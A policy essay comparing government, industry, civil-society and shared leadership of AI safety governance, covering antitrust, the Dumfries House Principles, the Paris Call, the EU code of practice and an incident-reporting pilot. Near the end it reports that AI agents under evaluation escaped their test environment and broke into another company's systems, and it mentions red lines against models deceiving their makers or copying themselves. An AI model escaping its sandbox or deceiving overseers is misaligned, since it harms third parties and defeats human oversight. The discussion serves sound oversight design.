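Nguyen and colleagues published their advice in July, when a supervised body still seemed likely. They consider the FINRA model a reasonable starting point but would divide the work. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools but could not fund any part of defining "safe". Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing a defence research organisation such as RAND with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

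The reason for this separation is the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, issuers paid the agencies that rated their securities, which damaged public trust when the crisis came. An AI developer that funds the people who set the standard it must meet puts them under similar pressure, even if nobody asks for a favour.

The paper's other proposals deal with access. A developer would commit money and models together for several years, including models it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Since models keep changing after a test, the body would certify a company's testing and monitoring process rather than a single model on a single day. The paper also proposes deciding in advance which findings to publish, which to give only to the developer and which to classify, because secrecy tends to spread if nobody has defined its limits.

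By these standards the Standards Authority has started badly, since the companies it would judge are choosing its leaders and drafting its remit. Nguyen and colleagues accept that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing, but they say it cannot supply "its own neutral convener". The companies could fix this fault by handing the founding work to outsiders before the launch.

In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) draws on lessons from finance to argue that self-regulatory bodies can be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. His colleague Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that developers are raising the alarm about their own technology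 while asking for more room to regulate themselves. Wilkins calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society.

The example of finance supports Steele's main point. FINRA oversees brokers, while public agencies regulate banks and insurers, so even a flawless FINRA could not have prevented the financial crisis, which began in mortgage lending and spread through the banks. An AI standards body that tests for bioweapons and hacking risks would likewise do little to address AI's effects on jobs or market power. Nguyen and colleagues partly agree, since they want protected funding for studies of privacy and other rights.

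An industry-led trial is compatible with Steele's argument, because a trial is supposed to be narrow. But by the same argument, the trial would do harm if politicians used it as an excuse not to legislate. The White House reportedly told the three companies to sort out standards first and wait for government later, which is some evidence that this could happen.

### When competitors agree to hold back

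American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a safety agreement can closely resemble one. If the three leading developers promise not to release any model until it has passed a common test, customers wait longer for new products, and a small rival that can't afford the test may lose business or give up. The companies might have excellent reasons, but in terms of competition they have agreed to limit what they sell.

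*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article, treats antitrust as the main legal constraint on private AI governance. It recommends transparent procedures, fair hearings for companies that face sanctions, and tight limits on what members tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum already has such limits, and says that its legal and technical arrangements for sharing information ensure compliance with antitrust law.

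The companies' antitrust risk depends on what they agree to do. Sharing a jailbreak with each other barely affects competition. A common testing standard affects it more, especially if customers start to insist on certification. A coordinated slowdown, which Hassabis wants the body he proposes to be able to arrange, comes closest to the kind of deal antitrust law exists to stop. Lawyers will therefore tend to steer an industry body without antitrust protection towards its mildest options.

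Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez competes with them, which gives him a reason to object, but 李 reports similar fears that the new body could shut out open-source developers. Government supervision may not prevent collusion either. The SEC's 1996 report on the Nasdaq stock market found that FINRA's predecessor, which the SEC supervised, had failed to act properly against dealers who coordinated their price quotes.

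The strongest legal remedies for antitrust risk require government action. Thomas wants Congress to pass an antitrust exception for safety coordination as part of a law setting up the body. Until then, he suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organise industry for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust liability, and they could submit their testing guidelines to CAISI for approval. The version of industry leadership now proposed, which lacks government oversight, is therefore the least able to organise the slowdown its founders say they want. An American exemption also would not bind competition authorities in Europe or Asia, where the same companies sell their models.

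### An American body with foreign customers

Hassabis presents the American body as a first step towards shared international standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he, Altman and Amodei all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. The three companies planning the Standards Authority are American, although Google DeepMind is based in London. All six members that the Frontier Model Forum listed in March are also American.

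AI companies' decisions affect people almost everywhere. If OpenAI stops its model from helping with a type of cyberattack, the protection reaches users in Nairobi as well as New York. But those users and their governments have no vote on the decision, so this would be an American experiment with effects abroad.

In Thomas's design, foreign developers must obey the body's rules to enter the American market but get no votes or board seats. He says foreign nationals can't obtain the security clearances that some tests require, and Congress would never let a Chinese company help write American rules. Foreign companies already list their shares in New York under rules they had no part in writing. He would make American cloud companies refuse access to closed foreign models until the body had certified the models. Open models, which anybody can download, would have to be on a government register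 before businesses could use them. He concedes that determined individuals would get around both rules.

Such an arrangement might protect the American market, but it is a poor way to win foreign support. Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, and recommend reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

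The argument that nobody loses ground under a common rule fails if only American developers slow down, because their Chinese competitors gain time to catch up. On the day Bloomberg reported Bessent's plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly through demands for government approval of models.

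Companies can most easily agree without a treaty when they already operate under the same government. Thomas, following a Google white paper, thinks the lasting answer for foreign models is reciprocity, in which each country tests its own developers' models and accepts other countries' approvals of theirs. Governments would have to negotiate such an arrangement.

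## The case for civil society in the lead

Companies and governments are both awkward hosts for an international experiment. A developer's competitors suspect that its rules will favour its own products, and a government's rivals suspect that it wants an advantage over them. A charity or university does not sell AI models or control access to chips, so it can invite OpenAI and Google, or American and Chinese scientists, without either side appearing to give way to the other.

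Civil society groups can also speak for people whom companies and governments tend to overlook. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes the G7 summit of June 2026 as a meeting of heads of state and technology executives, with everyone else watching. An artist whose work helped train a model, or a pensioner scammed with a cloned voice, has little chance of taking part in such a meeting, but a campaign group can at least put their complaints on the agenda.

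Charities can also begin early because they don't need legislation or a treaty, only money and willing participants. They can draft a rule while diplomats are still deciding who should attend the talks. Supporters of civil society leadership often cite biology, where scientists wrote their own safety rules before any government did.

### Asilomar and the biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some feared that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people.

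In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other joined DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Two of the signatories, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed much of the technique behind these experiments, so they were delaying their own work as well as other people's. Berg later recalled that all researchers observed the moratorium.

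In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the pause. They sorted experiments into four classes of risk and matched the precautions to the class. Researchers doing the safest work would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench, while those doing the most dangerous work would stay behind airlocks and shower on the way out. As a second barrier, which the scientists called biological containment, the riskier experiments would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs, and said the precautions should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

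The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on these rules in June 1976. The NIH funded much of American biomedical research, and a university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. Other countries, including Britain, wrote their own rules. Experiments then suggested that the dangers were smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1978. This sequence fits Sabel and Zeitlin's cycle, since scientists set a provisional rule, laboratories worked under it, and a public agency revised it based on the evidence.

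The process took 23 months from the letter to the guidelines, slightly longer than the AI institutes' network took to produce its first guidance. The biologists' advantage was that they stopped the risky work quickly, before writing the rules.

AI researchers have tried to copy that step. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Most signatories were asking somebody else to stop, whereas Berg's group included the people who would have done the experiments.

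Asilomar also had advantages that AI governance lacks. Most of the biologists worked at universities on public money, and the first big genetic engineering company, Genentech, didn't exist until 1976. Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted the same approach would work for newer disputes, because so many scientists now worked for companies. Frontier AI is an extreme case, and no single funder can cut off its developers as the NIH could cut off a university. AI is also harder to contain. The biologists could weaken a bacterium so that it died outside the laboratory, but nobody knows how to build a highly capable model that stops working when someone copies it.

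Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can design sensible rules and get colleagues to follow them for a while, but making the rules last took a government agency with a large budget.

### Scientists from China and the West

The nearest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of track-two meetings, in which experts from different countries talk outside official diplomacy. Four scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

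The participants have issued a joint statement after each meeting.

| Meeting | What the scientists agreed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Governments should require developers to register powerful models, and should set red lines that trigger an immediate shutdown. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about its abilities. |
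| Venice, September 2024 | Countries should prepare together for AI emergencies, developers should show that their models are safe before crossing set thresholds, and researchers should find ways for states to check one another's claims. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should provide safety assurances before deployment, and governments should agree on red lines that outsiders can verify. |

These statements are far more specific than most of what governments signed in the same period. The Beijing list is particularly useful because it lists things a tester could look for, but it is still far from being a test. Scores varied so much in the institutes' joint exercises that two countries could both forbid models from deceiving their makers and still disagree about whether a particular model had done so.

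The scientists can't make anyone adopt their lists, and few of them control what a frontier developer does. The claim to independence is also weaker for the Chinese participants than for a Western charity, because China allows little organised civil society outside the state's influence and senior professors there often advise the government. But those ties may make them more useful, because officials in Beijing are more likely to listen to them.

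In September 2025 some of the same people launched a public appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and several employees of leading AI companies. Its organisers were Russell's centre at Berkeley, a think tank called The Future Society, and the French charity CeSIA, which has since criticised the Paris Call. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. They gave examples of possible red lines, such as letting AI control nuclear weapons, but left governments to decide the list.

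The campaigners were therefore trying to lead only the first of Abbott and Snidal's five stages, agenda-setting. They had some success, since politicians now talk about limits on AI much more readily. Their deadline was too optimistic. At the end of November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, still hoped to negotiate a global agreement that leaders could ratify at a G20 summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

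### The Dumfries House Principles

The most prominent recent attempt began on 17 September 2026, when King Charles III invited about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers to Dumfries House in Scotland, the headquarters of his charity, The King's Foundation. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Stan (2026) reports in *We will not lose control of our destiny* that the executives made no public commitments that day.

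Another charity, the Ditchley Foundation, ran the discussions. It owns Ditchley Park and specialises in private talks on international affairs. Over the next eleven weeks it developed a text in confidential talks with the participants, according to Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The King later acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Ditchley published the result on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten principles, which amount to this:

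1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Power over AI brings responsibility, and those who hold it should answer for it.
5. Humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should make AI safe, honest and transparent from the start.
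8. People should share the benefits and the burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education, especially for young and disadvantaged people.

It isn't clear that anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among the developers that signed. But The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists no signatories, and names those companies, along with Microsoft and Amazon, only as employers of participants. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* relays a newsletter's report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke of "voluntary support". It is safest to say that the companies helped write the principles and that some, including OpenAI, publicly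 welcomed them.

Thesis9 found no penalty for companies that break the Ditchley Foundation's principles and no body responsible for checking compliance. Ditchley says it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. It wants the principles to help people ask the right questions when AI raises new dilemmas.

The King did bring rivals together. Huang had publicly opposed a new American regulator, while Hassabis had proposed one. According to ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), Huang argued at the September meeting that each company should decide for itself when a product is safe enough to release. Eleven weeks later both men's companies had contributed to the same document. They could do so because it doesn't resolve their disagreement. Its principle that prudence is common sense doesn't specify who decides what is prudent or when a developer must wait.

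Defenders of the principles can argue that shared values have to come first. Hassabis praised the initiative for looking "beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Thesis9 adds that campaigners and journalists can now quote the principles if a company behaves badly. Quoting them might embarrass a company that removed human oversight from decisions about medical treatment. It would help less in a dispute over whether a new model was safe to release, because the company could call almost any precaution prudent.

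Whether this counts as civil society leadership depends on who made the decisions. The King sent the invitations and Ditchley managed the drafting, but the talks were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Ditchley could have kept a sentence that Nvidia or OpenAI disliked. Nobody is judging the results. Asilomar was more open, since journalists sat through the sessions on condition that they published nothing until the end.

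The King's part is hard to classify because he is a head of state but has no say over British policy on AI, and he acted partly through a charity. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported beforehand that he would not give his own views, yet he opened the meeting by asking for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, said the gathering would have been impossible without him. The academic Andrew Rogoyski told the Associated Press that it also helped that Britain was not competing with the United States and China for the lead in AI. If they are right, the executives came mainly because of a monarch and a middle-sized country, and an ordinary charity would have struggled to gather the same people.

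Charities organised and hosted the process, but there is little sign that they had the final say. The principles are not yet an experiment, because nobody has promised to report on them or revise them. Ditchley could turn them into one without spending much, by asking each company to publish within a year what it had changed under each heading and inviting outsiders to compare the answers.

### Who pays

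The Partnership on AI, an older body, has tried something similar. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and Apple joined soon afterwards. They gave half the board seats to people from outside the founding companies, and brought in universities, charities and campaign groups as members. One of the first outside directors was Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, still a non-profit laboratory. He now runs one of the largest AI companies, and OpenAI has become another, so reserving a seat for civil society does not guarantee lasting distance from industry.

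In 2023 the Partnership published a framework for labelling and disclosing AI-generated images, video and sound. OpenAI, TikTok, the BBC and others endorsed it and wrote case studies of how they had applied it, which the Partnership published. Outsiders could compare these case studies, though each organisation was describing its own conduct. The Partnership has had less success in getting companies to stop doing things. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 because it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. The two had also disagreed over facial recognition, which Access Now wanted to ban.

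A body that doesn't take companies' money needs another source of funding. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, want foundations to provide it. They argue that a single government has trouble regulating AI because companies can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's Sam Altman briefly threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act. They think the only real solution is for governments to regulate together, but a stable intergovernmental body could take years or decades to set up.

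Harris and Deb therefore propose that foundations pay for an interim institution that would start work immediately. Its staff would include technical, legal, policy and social science experts. They would help governments that are drafting incompatible rules talk to one another, develop good practices, quickly try out forms of governance and publish what they learned. Harris and Deb say foundations suit this work because they can risk money on a prototype that may fail. A legislature finds that risk harder to justify to taxpayers, and a company will usually want a return.

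This is the fullest plan for an experiment led by civil society, and one merit is that its proposed institution would be temporary. The obvious difficulty is money. Harris and Deb estimate that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. About a third of that went to governance and policy, or roughly $17 million a year, which would have paid for seventeen good AI engineers at the $1 million salary Thomas gives. Most of the proposed work is convening and drafting, which costs much less than testing frontier models, so the plan is affordable if the institution leaves the testing to others. Deb has an interest in the argument, since he works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that funds work on responsible technology.

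Several of the field's largest donors have ties to the companies that such an institution would help govern. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in DeepMind and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. A researcher whose salary depends on such a donor may hesitate to criticise a company the donor has invested in.

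However, the record doesn't suggest that charities simply obey their funders. The pause that the Future of Life Institute demanded would have stopped Anthropic along with everyone else. METR, a non-profit that examines developers' safety claims, has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic too. A charity can also reduce its dependence by disclosing its funders, taking money from several with different interests, and asking for multi-year grants. These precautions don't remove the problem, but they would leave a charity more independent than an industry body whose members pay all its costs.

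### Whom such groups represent

Nobody elected Ditchley, the scientists who met in Beijing or the Nobel laureates who signed the red lines, while an elected government can at least claim to speak for its own citizens. Most of the organisations in this field are in North America and Europe, and their staff are often highly educated and already worried about AI. They may know much more about the risks of a new model than about what a call-centre worker in Manila wants from it.

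Asilomar had the same weakness. The organisers limited the agenda to safety, leaving out the ethics of altering genes and the technique's possible use in weapons. People who lived near the laboratories had no part in the discussion. In the summer of 1976, just after the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

The council then appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did this kind of research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides, and in early 1977 recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH rules with some extra precautions. They reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts, but this time residents had a say in it. A charity running an AI experiment could set up similar panels in several countries and agree in advance to publish and answer their recommendations.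 These panels would give the charity a better claim to speak for the public than a list of famous signatories does.

Some people in civil society would rather give the wider task to the United Nations. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, wants the UN's scientific panel to work with the government institutes on what to measure and how. All 193 member states established the panel. Finlay concedes the UN is imperfect but thinks no other body has its international reach.

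## The case for shared leadership

People who want one group to lead usually still give part of the work to the others. Thomas's industry body would need a government agency to approve its rules. Harris and Deb want foundations to pay for an institution that would mainly help governments. South Korea's public institute planned to expand its testing by working with companies such as Scale AI. Advocates of shared leadership would plan this division from the start and choose a leader for each task.

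The best argument for shared leadership is that each group has something the others can't easily acquire. Developers hold the logs, governments can demand them, and a charity might hear from an employee who thinks the company is hiding something but doesn't want to tell a manager or an official. Even a ministry with its own engineers may learn of an accident only when somebody inside the company reports it. Foreign governments may also doubt that the logs a company publishes are complete.

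Sharing the work also lets the groups check one another. A government would have more trouble hiding a bad result about its leading AI company if a foreign university ran half the tests. And if treaty talks stall, engineers can still exchange warnings. Some developers accept part of this argument. SecurityWeek reported that at the G7 summit in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI safety should not be left to technology companies and called for an international forum where countries could draw up guardrails.

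### Three ways to divide the work

Supporters of shared leadership disagree about whether anyone should be in overall charge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that no one should be, and predicts a "regime complex" of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the rest. These institutions would build scientific understanding, set standards, spread AI's benefits and protect collective security.

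Climate policy already divides leadership among several bodies. States negotiate under a UN convention, a scientific panel assesses the evidence, the Green Climate Fund pays for projects, and coalitions of cities and companies run their own programmes. This division allows each body's membership to suit its task. In AI governance, for example, a few military powers might negotiate limits on weapons, while companies and charities join governments in writing testing standards.

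In *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025), Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues defend overlap between AI governance bodies. They compare AI governance to the internet, where data can take another route if one link fails. They expect that when several bodies attempt the same job, some will succeed and others will fail, creating "natural experiments". They think it is too early to consolidate these efforts because nobody knows which risks will matter most or which countries will lead in AI.

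The comparison with the internet is limited because data arrives unchanged whichever route it takes, while figures from two reporting schemes that define "incident" differently can't be combined. A natural experiment also teaches little unless someone compares the results, which was Abbott and Snidal's complaint about private regulation. The Carnegie paper concedes that a network without a central coordinator can leave gaps and duplicate work, and that unhappy countries can turn to a friendlier body. It recommends agreeing on shared principles early and inviting rivals into at least some of the institutions. It cites cyberspace as a warning, because disputes among the major powers have badly fragmented governance there.

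In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that several partly independent centres watch one another. They are less interested in new international bodies. Each centre would use a power it already has and could act without waiting for the others. An AI company can publish the name of the person who can stop a training run. Legislatures can attach conditions to defence budgets, pension funds can vote their shares, and hospitals can refuse to buy a system if its maker can't explain who checked it.

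As evidence, Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty older safeguards, including quarantine, the football referee and the car recall, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted alone. But they chose safeguards that people still remember, so the list can't show how many similar rules failed. They also acknowledge that if customers and investors don't ask questions, the first company to be open will put itself at a disadvantage and gain nothing. Three of the four researchers work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

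A third proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, puts states in the lead, with the United Nations at the centre and defined responsibilities for companies, researchers and others. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) wrote it for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of a Chinese government event. The contributors included Alibaba, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies, as well as academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil. Zeng and colleagues regard fragmentation as a danger rather than a source of useful variety. They also argue that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading, which puts them nearly opposite Belfield, who wants to use chips as leverage.

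The UN-centred plan specifies most clearly who would settle a dispute, but it would take the longest to set up. The Carnegie and Brookings proposals mostly describe and extend what already exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan is the easiest to start, since one company could begin next week, but it mostly covers control inside companies rather than relations between countries.

### The Paris Call

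The most prominent attempt at joint leadership is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, France had not signed the governments' Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September. The Paris text nevertheless cites that call as part of its groundwork.

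Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call on the first day. So did ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four civil society groups, including LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

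The signatories made three commitments:

1. **Testing.** They will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that aren't sensitive in a standard format and set up a public repository, which could hold testing tools and risk assessments.
2. **Responsibility.** Developers will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, disclose their models' known risks, and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
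3. **Warnings.** Governments, researchers and developers will share information about serious incidents and early signs of danger. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

This is more specific than the Dumfries House Principles, and a public repository of comparable results would be very useful to anyone running an experiment. But several promises have large exceptions. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a company that already gives outsiders little access could argue that it needn't give more. The signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. They set no deadline and appointed nobody to judge progress.

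It isn't clear who keeps the official text. Canada's copy calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but omitted Sakana AI, leaving nine companies, and listed no civil society groups. These differences may be clerical, but they leave some doubt about whether civil society is a full partner.

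The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the Paris Call is weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. Two companies could both promise to manage the risk that a model will help someone build a biological weapon, yet one could accept ten times as much risk as the other. CeSIA had already made a similar complaint about European law in *Attachez vos ceintures*, which pointed out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without outside certification, whereas AI developers assess themselves against thresholds they chose. CeSIA's preferred remedy, set out in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, is an international AI agency, modelled on the nuclear one, that would set common red lines and verify that developers respect them.

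Defenders of the Call can reply that a limit is useless until people agree on how to measure it. The government institutes' pilot supports this point, since its three teams couldn't agree on one model's reading score. Common testing methods would therefore be a sensible first step towards common limits. CeSIA is still right that the signatories haven't promised to set those limits, and developers that dislike limits could keep refining the tests for years.

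### How Europe wrote its code of practice

The European Union has gone further in shared rule-making than the Paris signatories. Its AI Act describes the duties of companies that make general-purpose models in broad terms, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. Juha Heikkilä, a European Commission adviser whom Acosta quotes in *Governing advanced AI in practice*, says more than a thousand stakeholders helped write the code.

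Work began in September 2024. The Commission's AI Office appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Bengio, to run four working groups. Developers, academics, campaigners, copyright holders and officials commented on drafts published in November, December and March. The chairs finished in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect, but they produced a detailed rulebook in less than ten months.

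The first draft of the code included large-scale discrimination in its main list of systemic risks, dangers serious enough to affect society as a whole. By the third draft, the chairs had moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could consider. Human rights groups protested, but the final code names only four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights, but they have more discretion over which ones to pursue.

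Under the final code, these developers should also bring in independent evaluators. A company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These exceptions help small developers, but large ones could also use them to avoid outside evaluation.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that developers had enjoyed privileged access. The companies attended special workshops with the chairs, while most other participants relied on written comments and crowded online meetings. Developers had useful knowledge to offer at the workshops, because they would have to carry out the rules and knew which tests were feasible. But they could also claim that a rule they disliked was unworkable, with no critics present to challenge them. The Commission could have reduced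 the problem by inviting a few outside specialists to each workshop and publishing the minutes.

Even with this access, not every company liked the code. About two dozen companies signed it in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

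A company that refuses to sign the European code must still show some other way of fulfilling the same duties, and the Act allows the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. This helps explain why Google signed the code but not the Paris Call. Signing the code made it simpler to comply with a law that applied to Google anyway.

A thousand people had a say in the code's wording, but the Commission was in charge. It chose the chairs, set the timetable and, together with the member states, decided whether the finished code was adequate.

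### A pilot for sharing incidents

The Paris signatories' promise to share warnings could become an experiment. For example, one developer in each of Canada, France and Japan could join a one-year pilot for reporting serious AI incidents. The table shows what would probably happen at each of the five stages of rule-making under different leaders.

| Stage | Governments lead | Industry leads | Civil society leads | Shared leadership |
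|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: which incidents matter? | Officials emphasise attacks and national security | Companies emphasise faults they all face | Charities emphasise harm to the public, but may not know of accidents inside companies | Each group nominates incidents, and a small joint panel picks the list |
| Negotiation: what must a company report, and when? | Three ministries agree on definitions that fit three legal systems | Engineers write a form quickly, and lawyers remove commercial secrets | Researchers write a thorough form, which companies may reject | Engineers draft the form, researchers test it on past incidents, and governments set the deadline |
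| Implementation: where does a report go? | To the company's own government, which informs the other two | Directly to the other companies | To a database that a charity runs | A quick warning to the other companies, then a full report to all three public institutes |
| Monitoring: did companies report everything? | Inspectors demand logs where the law allows it | Companies trust one another | Charities rely on leaks and public evidence | Institutes check samples of logs, while a charity receives tips and publishes totals |
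| Enforcement: what if a company hides something? | Fines, if national law provides for them | Exclusion from future warnings | Bad publicity | The home government acts, and the charity reports whether it did |

Suppose an engineer at the Canadian company notices a test agent contacting an outside server. The agent has found a flaw in a software tool that all three companies use. If industry leads, the French and Japanese companies could hear about it that afternoon and fix the tool, but the public might never find out. If governments lead, Canadian officials may first want to check the report for secrets, so the warning could arrive after the flaw has caused trouble elsewhere. A charity could publish a clear account for everyone, but only if the company told it about the flaw.

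Under shared leadership, the companies would get the quick warning and the institutes would get the details a few days later. The pilot could borrow its deadlines from the EU code, which gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

A deadline works only if people recognise that something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A deadline that ran from a confirmed incident would not have covered those two months. The pilot should therefore also cover warning signs, such as unexplained outside traffic, even though this would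 produce many false alarms.

Before the pilot starts, the parties should agree on how to judge its results. They could measure the time from the first sign of trouble to the first warning, and count how often a warning helped another company find the same fault. The Frontier Model Forum has published neither figure for its own sharing agreement. The most revealing figure would be the number of unreported incidents that the institutes found in the logs. An industry-led pilot could produce it only by letting outsiders examine the logs, and a charity would need a contract giving it access to them.

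The shared version has the best chance of spreading warnings quickly and discovering what companies left out. It is also the hardest to arrange, because three companies, three governments and at least one charity would have to agree on secrecy, money and competition law before the first report arrived. A reasonable compromise would be to let the companies start exchanging warnings at once, with copies to the institutes, and add the log checks after three months. The companies would have to accept those checks in writing at the start, since they would have less reason to agree later.

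### Whether anyone would be responsible

The main objection to shared leadership is that it leaves nobody responsible. If the Japanese company never receives the warning, the Canadian company can say it told its institute, the institute can say it was waiting for the charity, and the charity can say it had no authority. Voters can punish a government and shareholders can dismiss a chief executive, but neither can do much to a committee that spans three countries.

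Shared work can be dangerous when a public authority relies too heavily on the company it is supposed to supervise, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing. The regulator had let Boeing check much of its own 737 MAX aircraft, and 346 people died in two crashes.

Putting a single leader in charge doesn't guarantee that it will act. Switzerland's financial regulator had clear authority over the bank Credit Suisse and worried about it for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

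Rosenbacke and colleagues give the best reply, which is to assign responsibility for each decision instead of for the whole system. Every important decision would have a named owner. Someone outside the company, who did not report to its chief executive, would have the authority to stop a short list of dangerous actions. The record would show who overruled any warning and why.

In the incident pilot, each company would name one person who must send the warning and a deputy for when that person is away. Each institute would name an official who must confirm that it arrived. If a warning went missing, investigators could find out within an hour where it stopped. The Paris Call, by contrast, assigns its commitment on warnings to policymakers, researchers and developers together, so if no warning system appears, it will be hard to say which of them failed.

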